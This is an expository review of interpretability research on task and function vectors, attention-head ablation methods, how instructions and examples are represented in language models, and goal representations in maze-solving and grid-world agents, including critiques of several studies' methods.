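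Heads other than the ten selected can also supply a working vector. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes a way to choose heads without patching, based on how far their outputs deviate from a statistical prediction. For one group of language tasks, only two of the ten heads chosen this way were also chosen by Todd and colleagues. Function vectors made from the average outputs of the new set of heads scored 0.40, compared with 0.27 for the old set.

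### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that an inserted task vector acts like a single worked example blended from all the examples in the source prompt. They use this idea to derive a limit for transformers with linear attention.

Suppose each example consists of an input vector x and an output vector y, and the model has to infer a matrix W that turns inputs into outputs. A linear attention layer can use the sum of yxᵀ over the examples as its estimate of W. Each example contributes a matrix of rank one, so several different examples can add up to a matrix of higher rank, but a single blended example cannot.

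A rank-one matrix W = uvᵀ can't, in general, carry out a task that works in both directions, such as changing "a" to "A" and "A" to "a". Everything W produces is a multiple of u, so if W turns x into y and y back into x, then x = a·u and y = b·u for some numbers a and b. W multiplies any multiple of u by v·u, so b = (v·u)a and a = (v·u)b. Therefore (v·u)² = 1, which means y = x or y = −x.

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B with prompts that mixed both directions. The first two columns give the accuracy of task vectors made for one direction alone:

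| Task | Vector, one way | Vector, reverse | Vector, both ways | Examples, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |
| Copying a letter | | | 98% | 100% |
| Opposites | | | 73% | 83% |

With letters, the vector usually produced the right letter but often in the wrong case. The exceptions were copying and opposites, which Dong and colleagues link to the two relations the theorem allows, y = x and y = −x.

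The pattern fits the prediction, but the theorem can't fully explain it. If everything W produces is a multiple of u, then W can't turn 26 lowercase letters into 26 different capitals either, yet the task vector did this with 91% accuracy. Llama's weights already link each letter to its capital, so the vector only has to select that link. A limit on what a model can infer from scratch therefore doesn't directly apply.

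The dummy query could also explain the errors. If the source prompt ends with "d →", the model is about to produce a capital, so its state at the arrow may contain "give the capital" instead of "switch the case". If that state were inserted after "B →", the model would produce "B" instead of "b". About half the answers would be wrong, which matches the observed result. Copying and opposites would be unaffected because each task uses the same instruction for every input.

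Dong and colleagues also found that a task vector can improve accuracy more than one real example does. On Llama-13B, accuracy on linguistic tasks was 85% with a task vector and no examples, compared with 56% with a single example. A blend of ten examples may define the task more clearly than one of them does. Using several vectors helped only a little. With four examples in the prompt, replacing the state at every arrow instead of only the last raised accuracy on the two-way tasks from 70.4% to 72.5%.

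### The token just before the answer

Hendel and colleagues took their vector from the last token before the answer. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) asked whether other tokens would work too. They put "Q:" before every input and, on a new line, "A:" before every answer, so each example contained the same five formatting tokens: "Q", its colon, the line break, "A", and its colon. They took the state at each of these tokens and inserted it at the same token in a prompt without examples.

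In Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, only the representation at the colon before the answer reliably transferred the task. The other four tokens gave almost no transfer on most tasks. Yet linear probes on any of the five tokens could identify almost perfectly which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated. Differences in vocabulary between tasks may have helped the probes, but accuracy was also high on nine tasks that used the same kinds of word lists.

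The difference makes sense if the model forms a task representation only when it needs one to predict the next token. The next token depends on the task at the colon before the answer, but not at "Q", where the next token is always a colon. Li and colleagues suggest that training may discourage models from using capacity on a task before they need to.

The distinction is not absolute. A classifier trained on the other four tokens could also identify the task at the colon before the answer, perfectly for most tasks and about 75% of the time for operations on lists, so the information it reads has a similar form at both kinds of token. Li and colleagues also partly restored the task by moving the state from the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer. The earlier colon must therefore contain some usable information about the task, although this information has little effect at its original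 token.

Task vectors generally improved as the source prompt got longer, up to the maximum of 32 examples. The exceptions were two counting tasks, in which the model had to say how many of three words were colours, or how many were fruits. On these tasks, the vector recovered less than half of the accuracy the model reached with 32 examples. Li and colleagues suggest that counting depends on intermediate steps that a single inserted state can't trigger.

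Tasks with several answers show the timing more directly. In one, the model had to give the opposite of the first word and then the maker of the second, for example turning "opponent, iDisk" into "ally, Apple". In these mixed tasks, a vector inserted at the colon usually restored only the first answer. Taking the state at the comma in a full prompt and inserting it at the comma between the answers restored the next answer 20% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. Inserting the colon's state there instead almost never restored it.

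Function vectors gave the same pattern in Qwen3 models, but Li and colleagues could not get them to work in Gemma 3. They suspect that Gemma's normalisation and growing residual stream make the added vector too small to have much effect. This would be the normalisation effect described earlier, where a fixed vector changes the residual stream less when the stream's norm is larger.

### A perfect probe score and no transfer

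Cheng and Zhang's *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the 2023 work. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of one of eight tasks, such as capitalising a word, repeating it, or giving its length. At the last token of the final example, a simple classifier identified the task with 100% accuracy from layer 4 onward. But when they replaced the state at that token with the average state from another task's prompts, the model never switched tasks, at any of the 28 layers. It also never switched when they replaced the state at the first token of the query, again at every layer, or at the separator between the examples and the query, which they tested at one layer.

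Replacing the states of many tokens at once could transfer a task from one prompt to another. At layer 8, researchers replaced the states of all the example tokens in a prompt about repeating words with states from prompts about capitalising them. The model then capitalised the new word in 96% of 50 trials. The success rate was 94% when they replaced only the states of the answer tokens, and 0% when they replaced only those of the input tokens. Nearly all the answer tokens' states had to be replaced. For three pairs of tasks that transferred well, replacing the states of ten of about 19 answer tokens worked in 10% of trials on average, compared with 90% for replacing them all.

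Most pairs of tasks did not transfer even then. Cheng and Zhang report an average of 16.7% over all 56 pairs, although the individual results in their table average 12.3%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. States from the capitalising task gave 100% transfer into prompts about doubling numbers, but this score may be misleading because a number has no capital form, so copying it would count as success.

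Cheng and Zhang conclude that the examples' answers jointly encode a template for the output, such as "one word" or "the word twice". The poor transfer between most tasks could also be because they averaged the states position by position. If the examples of two tasks have different lengths, a state from the middle of one answer may end up at the start of another.

The 2023 patch succeeded at the last token before the answer, which Cheng and Zhang do not list among the tokens they tested. The failures at the other positions are consistent with Li and colleagues getting almost no transfer from most earlier tokens.

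The examples left in the prompt also matter. If researchers replace the state at the end of the fifth example, the model can still learn the original task from the other four. In the main test by Hendel and colleagues, the target prompt had no examples. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because their patch also overrode examples of a conflicting task when the prompt contained them.

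The test has a further problem at the first token of the query, where the state represents the word that the model has to process. Replacing this state with an average over ten prompts removes much of the information about that word, so the model would probably fail even if it had switched tasks. In another test, adding noise to this state in the first half of the network lowered accuracy by 53% to 100%. Cheng and Zhang take this as evidence that the position is necessary for the task, but losing the input word would also lower accuracy.

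The results are compatible if information about the task reaches the last token in stages. Todd and colleagues found that their selected heads attend mostly to the examples' answers. Before these heads act, the evidence for the task is spread over many answer tokens, so changing a few leaves the rest intact. Afterwards, the last token's state contains the task information, so inserting that one state is enough. Cheng and Zhang's results across layers also fit this explanation. In their best-studied pair, replacing the example tokens gave 96% transfer at layer 8, 30% at layer 12 and 10% at layer 16. A direct test would replace the last token's state in the same model, on the same eight tasks.

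### How a state can mix several tasks

These experiments define a task vector by what happens when researchers insert it. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, define it by averages and study small transformers for which they know every task in the training data. In one experiment, each task is a biased die, and the model sees a sequence of rolls and has to predict the next one. The task vector for a die is

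average state after many rolls of that die − average state over all dice

After only a few rolls, the model can't be sure which die it is seeing. Yan and colleagues find that its state is then approximately

overall average + p(1)θ(1) + p(2)θ(2) + … + vector for the latest roll

where θ(k) is the task vector for die k and p(k) is close to the probability of die k, given the rolls so far.

Suppose two dice are equally common. Die A lands on six with probability 0.5, and die B with probability 0.1. Their task vectors are measured from the average of the two, so they are opposites, θ(B) = −θ(A). After a single six, the probability of die A is 0.5/0.6, or 5/6, so the task part of the state is (5/6)θ(A) + (1/6)θ(B) = 0.67θ(A). After two sixes, it is 0.92θ(A). The state moves toward the task vector as evidence accumulates, which may be why Li and colleagues' vectors improved with more examples.

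Yan and colleagues call this mode *task retrieval*, because the model only has to recognise a die from its training. It can't represent every new die in this way. With two training dice, all mixtures of the task vectors lie on one line, whereas the probabilities of a six-sided die have five dimensions. Yan and colleagues prove that if new tasks vary in many more dimensions than the task vectors span, a model that predicts them accurately must use states outside that span. (The proof assumes that small changes in the state cause only small changes in the prediction.)

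In their experiments, this second mode, *task learning*, used directions nearly at right angles to the task vectors. The theorem requires only some distance between them, not right angles. Task learning appeared only after training on enough different tasks.

In the formula for the state, the task and the latest token contribute separate vectors, so changing the task shifts the state additively. The correct prediction may still depend on the combination of task and token. In another experiment, each task is a set of rules for which symbol tends to follow which, so predicting the next symbol requires both the rules and the latest symbol. Yan and colleagues prove that two more transformer blocks are enough to compute the right predictions from such a state.

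Some tasks have no task vector in this sense. When the model had to follow a pattern of nested brackets scattered among random symbols, the relevant history did not reduce to a compact summary, and the formula failed. Yan and colleagues also report similar geometry in the middle layers of pretrained language models. Naming capitals is probably a case of retrieval, but it is generally hard to tell which mode a language model is using because nobody has a list of the tasks in its training data.

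### Two learned vectors instead of examples

A vector inserted in a middle layer can't affect the layers before it. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026) therefore adds its vectors to the input embeddings, before the first layer. A *readout vector* goes to the last token of the prompt and the words that introduce the answer. A *context vector* goes to most of the other tokens, including those of the question and the image it is about. Training adjusts only the two vectors, which have about 8,000 numbers in total.

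On a standard set of questions about photographs, LLaVA-Interleave-7B scored 27.7% without examples, 68.6% with eight examples, 62.6% with 32 examples, and 76.1% with the two vectors. LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, reached 74.7% with 19.7 million trained parameters. The comparison with examples is not quite even, because the vectors were trained on 1,000 questions with known answers.

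Adding either vector can change how the model divides its attention. Suppose the last token has the embedding (1, 0) and uses it directly as its query, a question token has the key (2, 0), and an image token has the key (0, 2). Without normalisation and the usual scaling, the scores are 2 and 0, so the question token gets 88% of the attention and the image token 12%. Adding a readout vector of (0, 1.5) changes the query to (1, 1.5). The scores become 2 and 3, and the image token gets 73% of the attention.

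By contrast, if the context vector adds (1, 1) to both keys, the last token's two scores rise by the same amount, so the ratio between the two attention weights doesn't change. But the context vector also changes the queries of the question and image tokens, which changes the information they collect from each other. Their keys in the next layer can then differ in new ways, which can shift the last token's attention in that layer. A prefix, unlike the readout vector, can't change the ratio between two tokens' weights in the layer where it enters.

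According to Ding and colleagues, the readout vector sets the format of the answer and the context vector adds evidence from the query. They conclude that the vectors mainly bring out answers the model could already produce. Because the vectors were trained to work, their success shows how much a fixed additive signal can do in a frozen model, but the same model may compute the answer differently when it reads worked examples.

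## Removing attention heads, and whether instructions and examples share them

Ablation can test which components a model relies on when it reads an ordinary prompt. Removing an attention head means replacing its output, because later layers need a number in every position. The usual replacements are zero, the head's average output over many prompts, and its output on a different prompt.

The choice can change the conclusion. Suppose a head outputs a single number, 6 on prompts that ask for a capital and 4 on prompts that ask for a currency. The rest of the model subtracts 5, adds 0.5 if other heads have detected a request for a capital, and names the capital if the total is positive. On a prompt that asks for the capital of Peru, the replacements have these effects:

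| Replacement | Head's output | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1.5 | capital |
| Zero | 0 | −4.5 | currency |
| Average over both tasks | 5 | 0.5 | capital |
| Average over capitals prompts | 6 | 1.5 | capital |
| Output on a currency prompt | 4 | −0.5 | currency |

Replacing the head's output with zero makes the model fail because zero is far below anything the head normally outputs, and later layers depend on the constant 5. The failure makes the head look essential, although it doesn't come from losing information about the task. Replacing the output with its average over both tasks removes only the task information, and the answer stays correct because the other heads also have that information. The average over capitals prompts doesn't remove the task information. Function vectors consist of such averages. Using the output from a currency prompt replaces the right task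 with the wrong one, so it tests whether this head can outweigh the others.

Researchers also need a baseline, since removing any group of heads may do some damage. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) compares zeroing the outputs of selected heads with zeroing the outputs of the same number of random heads, leaving all attention weights unchanged.

### Heads that stand in for each other

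A component can matter even if ablating it causes only a small loss. Thorat and colleagues' image networks lost little accuracy without their biases, although similar networks trained with biases alone did well. Within a single network, two heads might each add 1 to a total that only has to reach 1, so the answer would be wrong only if both were removed.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) raise the possibility that a feedforward layer relies on two attention heads but works reasonably well with one. They conclude that the effect of removing heads depends on the whole set removed and is not the sum of each head's separate contribution.

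They also found that removing most heads of certain kinds seemed to improve *in-context learning*, a model's ability to learn from its prompt. They measured this by how much the loss, the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability, falls between the 50th and the 500th token. Suppose the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a drop of 0.4. If removing heads raises these losses to 3.3 and 2.7, the drop grows to 0.6, although the model predicts worse at both positions.

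One way to deal with such dependencies is to adjust all heads at once. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by a factor between 0 and 1. They freeze the model's weights and train the factors to make the correct text as likely as possible, once with a slight pressure toward 1 and once with a slight pressure toward 0. A head helps with the task if its factor stays high despite the pressure toward 0, and interferes if its factor stays low despite the pressure toward 1. If the factor follows the pressure both times, the head makes little difference.

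They repeated this ten times for each task on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On tasks about syntax, between 68% and 73% of a model's heads helped in at least one run, but at most 1.5% helped in all ten. On mathematics, between 18% and 38% helped every time. Nam, Conklin and colleagues conclude that a model contains several sets of heads, with little overlap, that are each sufficient for a task. Whether a head matters then depends on which other heads are active. (Some of the variation could come from the fitting procedure, which may settle on different factors even when the model offers no real alternatives.)

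### Bayesian ablation

*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) considers all combinations of removals in a small feedforward network. The network receives an animal and one of 36 kinds of property, such as size or behaviour, and has to list the animal's properties of that kind. The kind of property is the task cue, which feeds into 24 units of its own. A *mask* keeps some of these units and sets the others to 0.

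Ordinary ablation measures how accurate the network is with a given mask. The Bayesian method reverses this and calculates how probable each mask is, given that the network does the task well. It treats all masks as equally likely beforehand and weights each one by p/(1 − p), where p is the network's accuracy with that mask. For two units that can stand in for each other, the result might be:

| Units kept | Accuracy | Weight | Probability of the mask |
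|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 19 | 0.33 |
| Only the first | 0.95 | 19 | 0.33 |
| Only the second | 0.95 | 19 | 0.33 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 1 | 0.02 |

The low probability of the last mask shows that the network needs at least one of the two units. If neither mattered, all four masks would have a probability of 0.25. Removing one unit at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

In the trained network, many units were highly active during a task but mattered little for it, so activity alone was a poor guide to which units were important. Nam, Campbell and colleagues also calculated how well a mask identifies the task it works for. Knowing the complete mask removed 82.6% of the uncertainty about the task on average, while knowing the state of a single unit typically removed about 4%. They conclude that the network represents tasks by combinations of units.

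However, these figures don't show that the units depend on each other, because 24 units that each gave a separate clue worth about 4% could account for the whole 82.6%. They also found that, within a task, dependencies between units reduced the uncertainty about the mask by only 4.6%, which supports this reading. The method can detect units that can replace each other, but this network seems to have had few of them.

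Zero was also an unusually safe replacement here, because the training included a "no task" condition in which all the task units were at 0. Applying the method to a language model would be much harder, because 24 units already have about 17 million possible masks, and each additional unit doubles that number. Nam, Campbell and colleagues suggest sampling masks instead, but acknowledge that the method may still be impractical for very large models.

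### Which heads learn from examples

Two kinds of attention head were the main candidates for explaining how language models learn a task from worked examples. An *induction head* continues repeated patterns. If "Lima" followed "Peru" earlier in the text and "Peru" appears again, the head attends to "Lima" and makes it a more likely next token. The second kind consists of heads whose average outputs form a function vector.

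In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models released between 2019 and 2023, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head for induction by giving the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and measuring how much, during the repeat, the head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. For the function-vector score, they used Todd and colleagues' test with shuffled examples. They then took the top 2% of heads on each score.

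In seven models, the function-vector heads and the induction heads had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores were still correlated. Function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector scores. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores could therefore also remove heads that contribute to function vectors.

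To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt ran each ablation twice, the second time keeping any head in the top 2% on the other score. They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages over the set of tasks. They then tested the models on prompts with ten examples, using different tasks from those they had used to select function-vector heads.

Without the exclusion, removing either group reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads did the most damage. With the exclusion, removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop, but removing induction heads was no worse than removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. The gap between the two groups grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally. Zeroing the heads' outputs, or replacing them with those of another random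 head, led to the same conclusions.

Olsson and colleagues had earlier identified induction heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning, which seems to contradict this result, but they measured the difference in loss between early and late tokens rather than task accuracy. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

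The comparison gives function-vector heads an advantage, because the researchers chose them for their effect on answers to worked examples, which the test also measures. They chose induction heads by where those heads attend in random text. Using separate tasks for selection and testing doesn't remove this advantage. Removing induction heads could also have a weak effect because other heads compensate.

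Ablating heads in a finished model can't show whether they mattered during training, either. In the seven models for which Yin and Steinhardt had earlier versions, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads at first had high induction scores, which then declined. The researchers suggest that induction helps a model develop the function-vector mechanism, but they did not test this by removing induction heads during training.

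### Function vectors from instructions

All these prompts demonstrated the task with examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city". The study used 50 datasets and mainly examined Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with and without *post-training*, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and suit people's preferences.

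The method needs a prompt that lacks the task, so that researchers can see which heads restore it. Shuffling the answers makes an example prompt uninformative, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues instead replaced the instruction with one of three kinds of text: random tokens to which the model assigned about the same probability as the instruction, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task. For each task, they used the five instructions that worked best from a large set written by another language model. They averaged each head's effect over the three replacements and over short and long instructions, then kept the 20 heads with the largest effects.

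Adding the resulting vector about a third of the way through the layers raised accuracy in the best models from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with no instruction or examples. It worked less well in Llama-3.1-8B without post-training, apparently because that layer was a poor choice for this model. On prompts with shuffled examples, vectors from examples gave higher accuracy than instruction vectors, which worked poorly there.

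Post-training made instruction vectors more effective. In OLMo-2, a model family with public versions from each stage of training, the vectors improved after training on sample responses and again after training on preferences, but hardly at all after the final reinforcement learning stage. In three of the models, but not in the smaller Llama-3.2 models, a vector from the post-trained version also substantially improved the same model's earlier version.

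The heads that Davidson and colleagues selected using instructions mostly differed from those they selected using examples. The two sets of 20 shared seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B, with or without post-training. This is still far more than chance would produce. Two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would share 0.4 heads on average.

Comparing only the top 20 heads can also exaggerate the difference, because a head ranked 20th for examples and 21st for instructions counts as unshared. This problem is greater for instructions, whose effects were smaller and more evenly spread over many heads. Random error in the ranking would also reduce the overlap, but the top heads changed little between short and long instructions or between the three replacement texts.

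Swapping the heads is a test that depends less on their exact ranking. Davidson and colleagues took the heads they had selected with instructions and built vectors from those heads' average outputs on example prompts. They also took the heads selected with examples and used their average outputs on instruction prompts. Both kinds of vector performed worse than the ordinary ones, but the first usually lost less accuracy. Heads selected for instructions therefore seem to carry some useful information when the prompt contains examples, while heads selected for examples are less useful for instructions. Vectors from unrelated heads, or from the heads with the smallest effects, left accuracy at or below the baseline.

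Adding both kinds of vector generally gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, as would be expected if they contained different information. As a control, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice. For some models and prompts, this helped about as much as adding both kinds, so part of the benefit must come from the stronger intervention.

The control doesn't show how large that part is. Adding a vector twice doubles its length, but the sum of two equally long vectors at right angles is only 1.41 times as long as either. A better control would scale a single vector to the length of the two vectors' sum.

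### Heads that name the task

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose outputs correspond to words describing the task. They converted each head's output at the last token into scores for words, as Hendel and colleagues had done with task vectors. They called a head a *lexical task head* if, for at least 10% of the prompts of a given style, at least one of its ten highest-scoring words was on a list of words describing the task.

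In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one such head gave "cities" for "The capital city of Japan is". It also gave "cities" when the prompt contained only pairs such as "England: London", so it can't have copied the word from the prompt. For questions about which company makes a product, the head gave "companies". Across 17 tasks, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of a task's lexical heads, counting only heads active on correctly answered prompts.

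To test whether these outputs affect the answer, Yang and colleagues averaged them over many prompts, scaled up the averages, and inserted them into prompts such as "Japan:". Averages from instructions and from examples had similar effects, recovering between 10% and 90% of the accuracy, depending on the task. Averages from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not have the same effect.

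The model also had *retrieval heads*, whose outputs correspond to the answer itself, such as "Tokyo". When Yang and colleagues strengthened the lexical heads, more retrieval heads produced the right answer. The word for the task therefore appears to help select which fact about Japan the model retrieves.

In another test, the model had to complete programs in JavaScript. Inserting moderately strong outputs from the lexical heads for Python made it switch to Python 90% of the time. With stronger outputs, it just repeated the word "Python". So the inserted outputs can promote the name of the task as well as performing the task.

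### Why equivalent prompts give different answers

Yang and colleagues use these heads to explain why a model may succeed with one wording and fail with another. Prompts that the model answered correctly activated more lexical heads, and more strongly, than prompts it failed. On 14 of the 17 tasks, the number or strength of active heads rose with accuracy as the researchers added examples. This correlation is weak evidence, since head activity and accuracy both grow with the number of examples.

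The better evidence comes from an intervention on failed prompts. Replacing the lexical heads' outputs with scaled-up averages from successful prompts corrected some of the answers. But the prompts were selected because the model had failed them, so accuracy started at 0% and no disturbance could lower it. The result should therefore be compared with the effect of an equally large change to other heads.

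Some failures seem to come from a competing task. In the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the task was to name each product's maker, but North Korea is both the maker and the country of the Hwasong-6 missile. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Compared with unambiguous prompts, prompts containing the Hwasong-6 example activated the lexical heads for "company" less and those for "country" more. Yang and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. It shows that the ambiguous example changes the balance between the heads, but not that this change causes the wrong answer.

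### Whether the findings conflict

Davidson and colleagues found mostly different heads for instructions and examples, and Yang and colleagues found mostly the same ones. They were selecting different things:

| | Davidson and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for selecting a head | its output makes the right answer more likely | its output corresponds to a word for the task |
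| Heads selected | 20 per model, by average effect across tasks | all that meet the criterion, separately for each task |
| Shared by instructions and examples | 7 of 20 or 4 of 20 | 73% on average |
| Heads the method can miss | those for which others compensate | those whose outputs don't correspond to words |

Yang and colleagues found little overlap between their lexical heads and the 20 main function-vector heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the findings don't contradict each other. Davidson and colleagues limit their conclusion to function vectors and acknowledge that they can't rule out a common representation elsewhere in the model. Yang and colleagues describe lexical heads as only part of how a model represents a task.

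Lexical heads can restore up to 90% of the accuracy on a task even though they don't rank among the function-vector heads. One likely reason is that researchers select function-vector heads by restoring one head at a time, whereas Yang and colleagues changed all the lexical heads together and amplified them. If many heads each make a small contribution, only the second method will show a large effect.

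Shuffled examples may also make lexical heads harder to detect. Shuffled capitals still show that the answer should be a city, so a head that outputs "cities" may already be active, and restoring its output would change little. An unrelated Wikipedia passage doesn't contain this clue. If this explanation is right, lexical heads should be more common among the heads selected with instructions than among those selected with examples.

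Another experiment by Nam, Conklin and colleagues supports the view that instructions and examples use partly separate mechanisms. They trained one set of factors on five tasks to preserve a model's accuracy with examples and destroy it with instructions, then tested the factors on a sixth task. When that task was forming plurals, accuracy fell from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. Training factors to preserve accuracy with instructions instead was less selective. Accuracy with examples fell to 0%, but accuracy with instructions also fell, from 98% to 21%. The factors separated the two well on three or four of the six tasks, depending on which one they were trained to preserve.

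These factors don't identify the heads that each format needs. They are trained to make correct answers to prompts in one format as unlikely as possible, so they may leave interfering heads on and turn off the heads that counteract them. The instruction prompts also included one example, so they were not purely instructions.

Both results would make sense if different heads recognise the task from instructions and from examples, but activate some of the same lexical heads. Turning off the recognition heads for one format would then leave the other working, even though the later heads are shared. The main experiments of Yang and colleagues can't confirm this, because they insert the outputs of lexical heads where the task is missing or has failed. A more direct test would remove the lexical heads on prompts where the model succeeds, while sparing the function-vector heads, as Yin and Steinhardt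 did with induction heads. If both formats rely on the lexical heads, accuracy should fall for both.

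## Case studies of goals in networks that act or choose

A task instruction such as "How many people are in this image?" specifies what to compute from the input. A goal specifies an outcome, and the network has to work out which action leads there from its present state. Suppose an agent in a corridor of numbered squares has to reach square 4. It should move right from square 2 and left from square 7. One unit is enough for this:

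total = goal − position

The agent moves right if the total is positive and left if it is negative. The goal enters as a bias, so changing it from 4 to 6 adds 2 to the total at every square. This changes the action at square 5 from left to right but doesn't change the action at square 2. This rule can fail in a maze, because walls can make the correct first step lead away from the goal.

A network can receive its goal as input or acquire it in training. When the goal is an input, researchers can run the same network with two different goals and compare the activations. An acquired goal is in the weights rather than the input, so researchers have to infer it from what the network does in new situations.

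### A goal learned from rewards

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a goal that a network had acquired. Other researchers had trained the network, which has 15 convolutional layers, by *reinforcement learning*, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions. During training, it saw a picture of a maze and earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the trained network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the square where the two routes part, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese.

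A layer about halfway through the network has 128 feature maps (channels) of 16 × 16 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 in which high activations marked the position of the cheese. They then replaced these 11 maps with those from another maze (activation patching). If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most likely action at the point where the routes split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If it was in the same place, the action changed in 11%, so the maps must contain something besides the position of the cheese. The 40% is harder to judge, because moving the cheese often leaves the best next step unchanged, and this network ignores the cheese in some mazes.

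The researchers could also redirect the network by editing a single activation out of 32,768. When they set one point in one of the maps to a high value, the network often walked to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. This did not work for every location, and it worked less well the further the target was from the route to the top-right corner.

To measure the effect, the researchers removed the cheese, picked each square in turn as the target, and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps on the direct path to it. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one map and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are per-step probabilities, not success rates. If every step of a ten-step path has a probability of 0.647, the network follows the whole path only 1.3% of the time. Moving the real cheese to the target worked better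 than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's position.

Mini and colleagues also tried additive shifts, using a "cheese vector":

cheese vector = activations with the cheese − activations without it

Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese. This had to happen at the starting square, where they measured the vector, because subtracting it there gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. Its effect at later squares is more informative. Adding the vector had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the network to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away. If these vectors represented how strongly the network pursues each goal, one would expect both adding and subtracting them to change its behavior.

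The edits to the maps changed where the network went, but probably not its goal. It acted as if the cheese were somewhere else, which in a person we would call a change in belief rather than desire. More recent work varies the object itself. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learn to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some of the mazes also contain a distractor that doesn't affect the reward.

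### A language model in a grid world

For a language-model agent, the goal can be part of the prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a map with one token per cell. The model wrote some reasoning and then chose one step toward the goal square.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes on activations from the last three tokens of the prompt, before the reasoning, and from three tokens after the reasoning. Each probe received the activations and the coordinates of a cell, and predicted whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. On 11 × 11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer reached 75.7% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. They conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

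This doesn't follow, because the linear probe had an almost impossible job. Its score for "goal" is

w·h + u·(column) + v·(row) + b

where h holds the activations. Whatever h contains, it raises or lowers this score equally for every cell. The linear probe therefore has almost no way to match the position of the goal with the cell it is being asked about, even if a different linear probe could read the goal's coordinates perfectly from h. Predicting the coordinates directly would be a fairer test.

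The nonlinear probe found the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. Depending on the size of the grid, it labelled between 83% and 99% of goal squares correctly, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. The square with the highest predicted probability was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on 15 × 15 grids. The extra goal labels may come partly from how the probe was trained. Only one of the 121 squares in an 11 × 11 grid is the goal, but the researchers repeated the rare kinds of square in the training data until all kinds were equally common, which tends to make a probe overpredict the rare kinds.

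What the probes could read changed after the model had reasoned:

| Property | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a cell | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Next action | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Distance to the goal | off by 3.2 steps | off by 2.7 steps |

Arghal and colleagues describe this as reasoning reorganising the representations, from a broad map toward the next action. But the two columns come from different tokens. The map remains at the prompt's tokens after the reasoning, and attention heads can retrieve it from there.

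Longer plans were harder to decode. Using activations from before the reasoning, the best probe predicted all of the next five actions correctly in 7.3% of cases. Guessing among four directions would succeed 0.1% of the time. But if the goal is down and to the right, most steps go down or right, and choosing randomly between those two gives five correct steps in a row 3% of the time. A probe that decoded only the rough direction of the goal would therefore score well above 0.1% without decoding a plan.

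The decoded maps might also explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that many failures come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. However, any inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance, and the true map predicted the agent's moves better overall. Repeating the analysis with equally inaccurate maps from unrelated runs would show how much of the 57.9% is due to chance.

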